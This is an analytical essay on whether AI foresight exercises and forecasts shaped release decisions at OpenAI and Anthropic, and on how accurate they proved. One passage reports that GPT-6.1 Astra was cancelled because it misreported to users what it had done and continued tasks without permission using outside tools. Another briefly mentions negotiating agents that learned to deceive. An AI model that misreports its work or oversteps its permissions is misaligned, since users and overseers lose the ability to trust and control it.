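A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if somebody makes a particular choice. Forecasters answer the same question once for each option, and the differences between their answers are an estimate of how much the choice matters.

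OpenAI did not publish its questions or the probabilities, so the example below is invented. The question is whether a rival will release a comparable model by the end of 2023 after less than two months of safety testing.

| Assumed launch of GPT-4 | Probability of a hasty rival release (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| March 2023, heavy publicity | 60% |
| March 2023, quiet | 52% |
| September 2023, heavy publicity | 45% |
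| September 2023, quiet | 41% |

With heavy publicity, waiting until September lowers the probability by 15 percentage points. Keeping quiet lowers it by 8 points in March but by only 4 in September. Doing both therefore lowers it by 19 points, less than the 23 the company would get by adding the separate effects of 15 and 8.

To decide whether to wait, the company also needs to know how bad a hasty release would be. Call that harm D, and call the cost of waiting C, including lost revenue and the benefits that users miss. If waiting affects nothing else, it is worthwhile when

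0.15 × D > C

so the harm would have to be more than about 6.7 times the cost. The forecasters can supply the 0.15. The ratio of harm to cost depends largely on what the company values, and good forecasters have no special authority on that.

By the end of December, rivals would have had more than nine months to react to a March launch but less than four to react to one in September. Part of the 15-point difference in the example might therefore arise because a September launch delays the race without making it less intense. To check this, the organisers should ask the same question about the end of 2024.

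If the forecasters believe that OpenAI would wait only after finding a dangerous flaw, their answer for September will partly reflect the flaw. The question should therefore include the assumption that the company waits by choice and that everything else stays the same.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to check afterwards, because only one of the four launches can happen. If OpenAI launched in March with heavy publicity, somebody could score the 60%, but the other three probabilities would remain untested, and so would the 15-point difference the decision depended on. A forecaster's record on questions that events have settled is a good reason to consult them, but it does not show that they can estimate the effect of a choice nobody made.

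#### What OpenAI did, and what it left out

The GPT-4 System Card reports that forecasters recruited by OpenAI predicted that two changes would reduce the risk of the release accelerating AI development: delaying it by a further six months and publicizing it more quietly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without the further delay. The six months of safety work that OpenAI describes had already taken place, so they were not the delay the forecasters had considered. The launch was not especially quiet either, as OpenAI streamed a demonstration live to the public.

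OpenAI partly answers the forecasters on publicity in the system card, writing that recent launches had shown the limits of keeping quiet, especially when a product offers new abilities that are easy to use. It gives no answer on the delay.

It also leaves out how many forecasters took part, when they answered, what signs of acceleration they considered and what they thought of the commercial options. The most serious omission is the size of the predicted effects. If waiting would have lowered the chance of a dangerous race by one percentage point, launching in March was easy to defend, but a reduction of 30 points would have required a strong justification. OpenAI did describe its approach to these forecasts as experimental.

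The company may have considered the delay and rejected it for good reasons. A delay would have kept a useful model from users, and a less careful competitor might have launched first. But outsiders can't tell whether the company seriously considered it.

The outside testers had a clearer effect on GPT-4. According to the Federation of American Scientists, more than 50 people looked for faults, and OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model. OpenAI says specialists' evaluations also helped it decide which automatic tests to build. These findings changed the model's behavior and could go to the engineers responsible for it, whereas advice to wait six months had to go to the company's leaders, who would also have to accept what the company lost by waiting.

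#### ChatGPT's quiet launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three and a half months before GPT-4. It presented the chatbot as a modest research preview and built it on GPT-3.5, an older model that its business customers were already using. ChatGPT nevertheless became extremely popular. By early February 2023, Microsoft had launched a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology, and Google had announced a rival chatbot, Bard.

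OpenAI was probably thinking of ChatGPT when it wrote about the limits of quiet launches. The forecasts were about the company's most capable model, but ChatGPT, which gave an older model a simple interface, had already started the rush.

This also makes the forecasters' advice harder to assess. Their estimates may have been out of date by March if they answered before ChatGPT came out, because they had a calmer industry in mind. If they answered afterwards, they knew that a race had begun and still thought a delay would help. Either way, nobody can judge the forecasts by the race in 2023, because there is no good way to separate GPT-4's effect from ChatGPT's.

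#### Why decision-makers neglect forecasts

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, say that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because most forecasts do not show how a decision would change the outcome. Officials who learn that an event has a 20% chance of happening still don't know whether any policy would make it less likely. They recommend conditional questions instead. The report is mainly about forecasts of artificial general intelligence, and it makes this recommendation chiefly to the US government, but the reasoning applies equally well to companies.

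The forecasters for GPT-4 had already compared options and predicted that a delay would help, but OpenAI launched without it. Comparing options may make a forecast more useful and still not change a decision. Sarma and colleagues give two reasons for this. People who accept the same forecast can choose differently because their values, constraints and tolerance for risk differ, and planning seldom takes account of forecasts unless senior people organise it that way.

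A company could deal with the second problem by deciding in advance what it would do with the answers. Before seeing any probabilities, OpenAI could have stated how large a predicted reduction in racing would justify a delay, and named the executive who would have to explain a decision to go ahead anyway.

### OpenAI's council on well-being and adult content in ChatGPT

A one-off exercise ends before the company decides, so its participants may never learn the outcome. A standing council can follow a product for longer and ask what became of its advice. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (14 October 2025) introduced a group of specialists in areas such as child development, mental health and human-computer interaction to advise on ChatGPT and on Sora, the company's video generator. The council can raise questions and help define healthy use, but OpenAI remains responsible for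 its decisions.

OpenAI had consulted some of the members informally before then, while it was developing parental controls. It says they helped it decide which controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager seemed to be in distress, and that they helped make the tone of the messages caring. This is one of the more specific accounts of expert influence on an AI product, but it comes only from the company and concerns how to carry out a plan OpenAI already had.

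Later on the day OpenAI introduced the council, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to verified adults. He had not warned the company's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*.

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. The council's members unanimously objected, though OpenAI had already told them that it intended to go ahead. They argued that erotic conversations could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways around the restrictions. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

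According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), OpenAI first planned to launch erotic content in ChatGPT in December 2025, and then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch, saying it wanted to focus on other products. Later that month it told the *Financial Times* that it had shelved the feature indefinitely. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

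The council gave its advice before the planned launch, and OpenAI changed its plan in the direction of that advice. OpenAI said it did so because it wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachments, which was one of the council's main concerns.

But there were several other possible causes:

- Some investors thought the feature offered too little profit to justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation.
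- Employees had concerns of their own, including compulsive use and the loss of real relationships.
- The age-detection system at times took about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, as many as 12 million of them could have got through.
- When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also described illegal acts, and this proved difficult to filter out.
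- At least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

Press accounts differ on how much the council mattered. The Next Web includes the advisers in the revolt but suggests that the investors may have been decisive. Android Authority attributes the decision to staff and investors and does not include the advisers. The timing also somewhat weakens the case for the council's influence, because OpenAI heard its unanimous objection in January and still planned to launch within weeks. The council plausibly influenced the decision, perhaps as one of several combined pressures.

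The public knows of the objection only because somebody told a newspaper. If OpenAI published the council's formal advice and its own replies, outsiders would have better evidence for judging the next disagreement.

### What drove the restricted releases of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released several models to far fewer people than usual, or withdrew them. Both companies explained these decisions more fully than OpenAI had explained the timing of GPT-4.

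#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic says it limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the results of its tests of the model's hacking ability. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model for dangers such as loss of control and help with cyberattacks, and the company included their results in its overall assessment. Anthropic does not mention a foresight workshop in its account of the release decision.

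Anthropic's formal policy would have allowed a wider release, since the company judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. The decision to limit the release therefore also rested on a judgement that defenders should get the model first, which could not be derived from test scores.

#### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the US Department of Commerce forced the next restriction by banning anyone who was not a US national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban even covered foreign employees of American companies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later. The government partly relaxed its position on 26 June and lifted the order a few days later.

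The reasons for the order are less clear. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes two theories. One is that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. The other is that the ban continued a dispute over the limits Anthropic wanted to place on the Pentagon's use of its models. The order clearly caused the withdrawal, however. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the order but had to comply.

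#### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that it was doing so at the US government's request and that this kind of process should not become normal. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts the group at around 20 companies, all with government approval. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had raised concerns.

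In the same announcement, OpenAI also justified the phased release by citing the jump in capability together with uncertainty about its risk thresholds, which it argued can't cover every way people might use a model. The model stayed below the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk because, in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

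On its own, OpenAI might have phased the release somewhat, but probably not this much. It had been briefing the government for a month and did not expect severe restrictions. It said at the time that a staggered launch was not its preferred approach. After further tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the company announced a public launch for 9 July, less than two weeks after the preview began.

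Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official who insisted that OpenAI had needed no permission and that companies decide when to release their models. The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market, which supports that reading because it gave Anthropic's competitors good reason to agree to government requests.

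#### GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of a company stopping its own release came in September, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was not reliable enough to release safely.

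This decision meets all four tests about as well as any corporate decision could. The results came before the launch, the company explained them publicly, it abandoned a definite plan, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) likewise gives safety as the reason. But the evidence came from internal testing of a working model, without a foresight workshop.

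Test results have some practical advantages over a workshop's advice. The company's own staff produced these results, which showed that the model it was about to sell did worse than an earlier one in some ways. A company that ignored them would knowingly release a product that was worse in those ways. The council's warning about emotional dependence concerned people who had not yet used the feature, so executives could more easily hope it was wrong.

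Foresight may still have contributed earlier, by helping laboratories decide what to test. The 2018 report on malicious use discussed the automation of cyberattacks long before any language model could carry one out, and laboratories now routinely test for that ability. This influence is plausible but would be very difficult to trace to a particular workshop.

### The four tests applied

The table includes capability tests and government action, so that readers can compare the evidence for them with the evidence for foresight exercises.

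| Decision and possible influence | Did it come first? | Is the advice or finding on record? | Did the company depart from its earlier plan? | Can other causes be excluded? | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-2: the 2017 workshop | Yes | Yes, in general terms | It broke with earlier practice | No | Plausible |
| OpenAI sets access rules for GPT-3: the 2020 discussion | Only before general access | Yes, without names | Partly in the direction of the advice | No | Possible, but weakly supported |
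| OpenAI launches GPT-4: the forecasters | Yes | In outline, without probabilities | No further delay | The question does not arise | None visible on timing |
| OpenAI designs parental controls: future council members | Yes | Only in OpenAI's summary | Unclear | No | Reported by OpenAI, on priorities and wording |
| OpenAI shelves adult content: the council | Before the planned launch, but after the announcement | Through press reports | Yes | No | Plausible |
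| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview: capability tests | Yes | Yes | It broke with earlier practice | Anthropic gives no other cause | Documented |
| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a government order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Documented |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6: a government request | Yes | Yes | Yes, in how few partners got access | Mostly, though OpenAI also cites the model's abilities | Documented |
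| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra: internal tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | OpenAI gives no other cause | Documented |

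## How earlier predictions compare with what happened

The accuracy of a foresight exercise has to be checked separately from its effect on decisions, because an exercise can be right and change nothing, or can persuade a company to guard against a harm that never comes. More than five years have passed since the GPT-3 workshop, DeepMind's catalogue and the workshop on influence operations, which is long enough to compare some of their predictions with what happened.

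### Precision and recall

Suppose the maker of the AI toy lists 20 possible harms before launch. Over the next two years, researchers and reporters document 10 harms, and 6 of them were on the list. The list's precision, the share of foreseen harms that occurred, is 6 out of 20, or 30%. Its recall, the share of actual harms that were on the list, is 6 out of 10, or 60%.

A longer list usually has better recall and worse precision. If the company had added 30 entries and two of them had come true, recall would have risen to 80% (8 of 10) and precision would have fallen to 16% (8 of 50). The longer list is worth making if each extra entry takes an hour of testing, but not if each could delay the launch.

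Vague entries inflate both figures because an entry such as "The toy will affect family life" would count as a hit almost whatever happened. A more specific entry, such as "Within a year, a newspaper will report that a child told the toy about abuse and the company did nothing", could clearly turn out false.

Hindsight has a similar effect. Someone who knows that children grieved when the company discontinued the toy may decide that the entry "over-reliance" covered their grief. The company can limit this by writing down before launch what would count as a correct prediction.

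Preventing foreseen harms, by contrast, lowers both precision and recall, which makes the forecasts look worse than they were. If the company had fixed four of the six foreseen harms before launch, only two of its 20 predictions would have come true, and precision would have been 10%. The public would have seen six harms, two of them on the list, so recall would have fallen to 33%.

Recall is also a weak measure because nobody has a complete list of the harms a technology has caused. People tend to look for the harms they expected, so they are more likely to find those.

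### Should accuracy count at all?

Katzman and colleagues would judge a foresight exercise by how the team ran it, what the team did with the results and how it prepared for harm it could not prevent. They reject accuracy as the test of success because a predicted harm may not occur if the team acts to prevent it.

It is fair to judge a single team by its conduct, because a reviewer can check conduct within months, while some harms take years to appear, and a careful team should not lose credit because of one freak event. But this requires somebody to already know which processes work. A company with one free afternoon must choose between a Futures Wheel, a panel of forecasters and a list written by a language model, and judging conduct doesn't help it choose, because a team can conduct itself well with any of them. A team could also invite the right people, answer every concern they raised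 and still miss the harm that mattered most.

Katzman and colleagues partly allow for this, since they want the evaluators of their imagined veterans' chatbot to ask which methods found real harms. Answering that requires some measure of accuracy, and there is little evidence available. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, it is still unclear whether superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, can usefully estimate how much an AI ability would help with a given step of a cyberattack. Participants also discussed using language models as simulated experts. Some worried that nobody had shown this to work, but there was strong interest in testing it.

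Some predictions remain easy to score even when developers act on them. For example, one company's safeguards do not change when another company's model passes a test. Predictions of misuse can also be scored by whether people attempt it. If OpenAI bans a gang for running a scam with ChatGPT, anyone who predicted such scams was right about the threat, even if the ban came before anyone lost money. To score predictions of other harms, an evaluator needs to know both what the team predicted and what it did in response.

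### Five statements from the GPT-3 workshop

The summary by Tamkin and colleagues includes five statements about the future that people can now at least try to score.

| View expressed in October 2020 | What happened | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models that handle images and sound as well as text will become more common and more capable | They did | Right, with no date given |
| Developers may have a lead of six to nine months before others can reproduce their results | GPT-3 had no free equivalent 21 months after its publication | Too short for free copies, unclear for private rivals |
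| Automated disinformation will be much cheaper than the human kind (disputed at the workshop) | Propagandists adopted language models | Right about use, unsettled on cost |
| Language models will affect how students write essays and how teachers assess them | They did | Right, with no direction or size given |
| Leaving companies to decide which jobs to automate will probably turn out badly | Some jobs disappeared and others appeared | Too vague to score |

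The prediction about images lacks a date, and its only public record appeared after its first success. Tamkin and colleagues finished their summary in February 2021, and a footnote mentions that OpenAI had by then released DALL-E, its image generator. They may have reported the discussion faithfully, but they already knew which remark had come true.

The estimate of the lead has no starting point. The lead should have ended between November 2020 and February 2021 if it began with the GPT-3 paper of May 2020, or between April and July 2021 if it began with the workshop. Shevlane found no freely available equivalent in February 2022, so the estimate was too short for free equivalents in either case. The estimate is harder to check for private models, because a company can train a model long before announcing it. DeepMind had published research on its own large model, Gopher, by the end of 2021.

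The earliest evidence on jobs comes from OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). Seventeen months after the workshop, the company reported very large productivity gains in tasks such as copywriting and summarising, which had sometimes contributed to job losses and sometimes to new jobs, but it did not know the net effect. OpenAI first noticed effects in or close to the kinds of work that workshop participants had called enjoyable, such as creative writing and summarising reports.

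The workshop could score 80% or zero, depending only on the scoring rule. A generous scorer could count four of its five predictions as correct. A scorer who accepted only predictions with a number or a date could score just the one about the lead, and would mark it wrong for free copies.

### Four risks that DeepMind anticipated

In their 2022 paper, Weidinger and colleagues expected more of their "anticipated" risks to become "observed" ones over time. The table lists four risks labelled "anticipated" in 2021 and dates the evidence that people were using language models in these ways in the real world. It excludes laboratory demonstrations. The misuse may have begun before the dates shown, because it can go unnoticed or unreported for years.

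| Risk labelled "anticipated" in 2021 | Evidence of real use, at the latest |
| --- | --- |
| Cheaper and more effective disinformation | First half of 2024 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | February 2025 |
| Code for cyberattacks | October 2025 |
| Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | February 2026 |

DeepMind finished its research in summer 2021, so evidence of disinformation took up to about three years to appear, and evidence of censorship up to four and a half. A company that reviewed such a list one year after release might have crossed off all four.

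**Disinformation** is an example of how much a risk's label depends on what counts as an observation. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues changed its label from "anticipated" to "observed", before OpenAI had published any threat reports. They cited a student who used GPT-3 to write a convincing fake blog post, but their 2021 report had already described the same episode.

The prediction about **fraud** most closely matches what happened. The 2021 report said scammers usually automated only the opening message, and a person took over once the victim replied. It said a language model might keep the conversation going for several rounds to identify gullible people at little cost. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian gang that did much the same. Its adverts led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent them to Telegram,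 where human scammers and automated software pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". The gang's messages suggest it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this.

**Cyberattacks** developed more gradually. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025), Russian-speaking groups tried to use OpenAI's models to improve malware components, including programs that steal passwords. IT Brew (2025) reports that OpenAI saw no sign of attackers gaining new offensive capabilities from its models. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview was finding and exploiting unknown flaws by itself in Anthropic's tests. Weidinger and colleagues had expected models to write working code with less and less human help, but had not said when.

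The prediction about **censorship** matches later events more closely in purpose than in method. The 2021 report predicted that governments would use language models to find dissent in large amounts of text. OpenAI later banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had described a campaign to silence critics at home and abroad, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The campaign's tactics included reporting dissidents' social media accounts for invented abuses. The user used ChatGPT to edit progress reports on the campaign, although the campaign also ran other AI models on its own computers.

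All four predictions were correct, but this is weaker evidence of the catalogue's accuracy than it seems, because they concern misuse that passes through a model provider's servers, where the provider can collect evidence of it. The catalogue also anticipated harms to job quality and to artists' incomes. These depend on the wider economy, and Weidinger and colleagues warned that such effects would be difficult to separate from those of other causes.

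### What OpenAI got wrong about misuse

In March 2022, OpenAI compared its expectations about misuse with almost two years of experience. It had designed its rules and detection systems mainly around misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its programming model. It then caught hundreds of people misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

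OpenAI wrote that it had either not anticipated these uses or not expected them to be so common. A team needs more imagination if it never thought of a harm, but better estimates if it thought of the harm and ranked it too low. OpenAI seems to have ranked spam too low. The GPT-3 workshop's research agenda already included the question of whether spammers or governments were the greater worry, but OpenAI's first defences were aimed more at propaganda. Miles Brundage helped write both that agenda and the 2022 account.

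The company also misjudged the form propaganda would take. In earlier campaigns, people had written long misleading articles, so OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. A trial of longer outputs then showed that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think short posts, which can make misleading content look more popular, might be the greater danger.

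OpenAI's staff also misjudged GPT-3's purpose. They first saw it as an internal research project rather than a product, and filtered toxic text from its training data less aggressively than they might have. Even a correct list of harms would have been of limited use to them, because they were wrong about who would use the model.

The account does not break down the hundreds of cases by type, so outsiders cannot calculate how common each kind of misuse was. It is still valuable because few developers have published a comparison of their earlier fears with what they found.

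### How propagandists used the models

In their report on the 2021 influence operations workshop, Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that language models would be useful to propagandists. That has proved correct. OpenAI's later reports describe many influence operations that used language models, and also provide evidence on four narrower expectations.

The first prediction was that models would improve the content of propaganda. They probably did, but this seems to have mattered less than expected. In the February 2026 report, OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. It concluded that the popularity of the posting account was probably more important. Some of the posts were short comments that Rybar, a network of Russian origin, produced in batches for accounts that seemed to come from different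 parts of the world. This fits OpenAI's revised view, from 2022, that short texts were the bigger concern.

Goldstein and colleagues also expected automation to change how propagandists operate. The operators described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT to write posts, and also code to automate logins and manage activity on several platforms. Among the published cases discussed here, however, the closest to a chatbot that persuades people one at a time is the flirtatious receptionist, whose creators were trying to make money.

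A third expectation was that fluent text would remove the language errors that investigators use to recognise foreign operators. It did not remove every clue in one case, where people sending suspicious emails to American officials and analysts claimed to work for a company in Hong Kong. OpenAI noticed that they wrote their instructions to ChatGPT in the simplified characters typical of mainland China. This evidence is available only to a company that can read the instructions, so it is lost if the operators run a model on their own computers.

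The workshop's report warned that restricting access would achieve little if propagandists had good alternatives. When the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, it refused, but the user's later reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help.

Two influence operations that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 are relevant to the old dispute about cost. In one, a Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published was apparently original work by local employees who did not know whom they were working for. The group used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, but mostly to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT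 Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, a rating it had not given to any operation it disrupted before. In the other, an Iranian group invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

The Russian case somewhat supports the workshop participant who doubted that machines would replace paid writers, while the Iranian case somewhat supports those who disagreed. Neither case includes the cost comparison that both sides wanted. All these cases come from a company that sees only its own users and reports only the operations it detects, so the most skilful ones may be missing.

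### Emotional dependence and autonomous agents

The published summary of the GPT-3 workshop does not mention people becoming attached to a chatbot. Its closest remark, that managing a suicide hotline safely is much harder than detecting patterns in text, is not about dependence.

DeepMind's 2021 catalogue came closer to what happened. In an invented exchange, a user says they need therapy "Or a friend!" and the model claims to be a qualified therapist. The catalogue anticipated companionship chatbots and warned that people might trust a humanlike system too much and tell it private things. It also said chatbots might encourage excessive use, as video recommendations do, and leave people feeling worse. But the emotional harm it named was disappointment when the model proved unsuitable. It did not describe a user who withdraws from other people or cannot bear to lose the chatbot.

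By 2026, OpenAI's advisers were warning about emotional dependence, and the company faced lawsuits over users' deaths. Whether DeepMind foresaw this depends on how broadly one interprets "overreliance". Its researchers arguably identified the cause, which is that people respond to software as they would to a person, but missed the most serious consequence.

The early exercises dealt even more briefly with autonomous agents, programs that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Tamkin and colleagues devote one sentence to "embodied" agents, which learn by interacting with their surroundings, and report that participants thought it especially important to match these agents' aims to human values. In DeepMind's catalogue, an "agent" is usually just a program that holds a conversation. The catalogue describes an experiment in which two negotiating programs learned to deceive, but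 it leaves out risks that depended on abilities several years away. The workshop on influence operations was about text.

This omission mattered later. One reason OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra was that the model tended to continue tasks without asking permission. Nobody could have tested GPT-3 for this in 2020, since it could only return text, but participants in a futures exercise could still have asked what would happen if someone connected the model to other software.

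Both harms came largely from how companies later turned the technology into products, either as a constant companion or as an agent with access to tools. This is a reason to repeat a foresight exercise whenever a developer gives a model a new interface or new abilities, even if the model itself has barely changed.

### Forecasts of biological risk

Forecasts with numbers and dates are much easier to check than lists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study of whether language models might help someone cause an epidemic. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters chosen for their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts (59%) had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

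The participants estimated the probability that human action, accidental or deliberate, would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the estimate under various assumptions about what AI could do and what precautions were in place. The experts' median answers included these:

| Assumption | Probability for 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
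| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

At 0.3% a year, such an epidemic would happen about once in 333 years on average, and at 1.5% about once in 67. In the influenza scenario, the precautions removed about nine-tenths of the increase from AI (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). These precautions included keeping the most advanced models' weights private, making it harder to trick the models into giving forbidden answers, and checking the customers and orders of companies that make genetic material.

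The median participant did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. Safeguards could not have distorted this result, because the question was about what a model could do in a test.

The participants gave the 1.5% figure for a world in which the test result arrived by early 2026. They may also have assumed faster progress in other abilities in that world, which could explain part of the increase, so their estimate does not establish that the risk is now 1.5%.

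The probabilities themselves will be very hard to check. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, a forecaster who said 0.3% will have given that outcome a 99.7% chance, and one who said 1.5% will have given it 98.5%. Even ten such years in a row would favour the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.13:

(0.997 / 0.985)¹⁰ ≈ 1.13

A later experiment tested a step between the model's score and the epidemic. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to forecast how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

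| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. Most participants in the earlier study had expected AI to take much longer to do well on the virology test than it did, whereas this time participants greatly overestimated how much language models would help novices. Apparently, the models of mid-2025 could answer difficult questions about an experiment without enabling a beginner to carry it out. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate of the probability of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

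The groups of forecasters were small, so their ranking is uncertain. But although the virologists had the laboratory experience that someone evaluating the process would look for, their median forecasts were the furthest from the results. Parry and colleagues could discover this only by scoring the forecasts.
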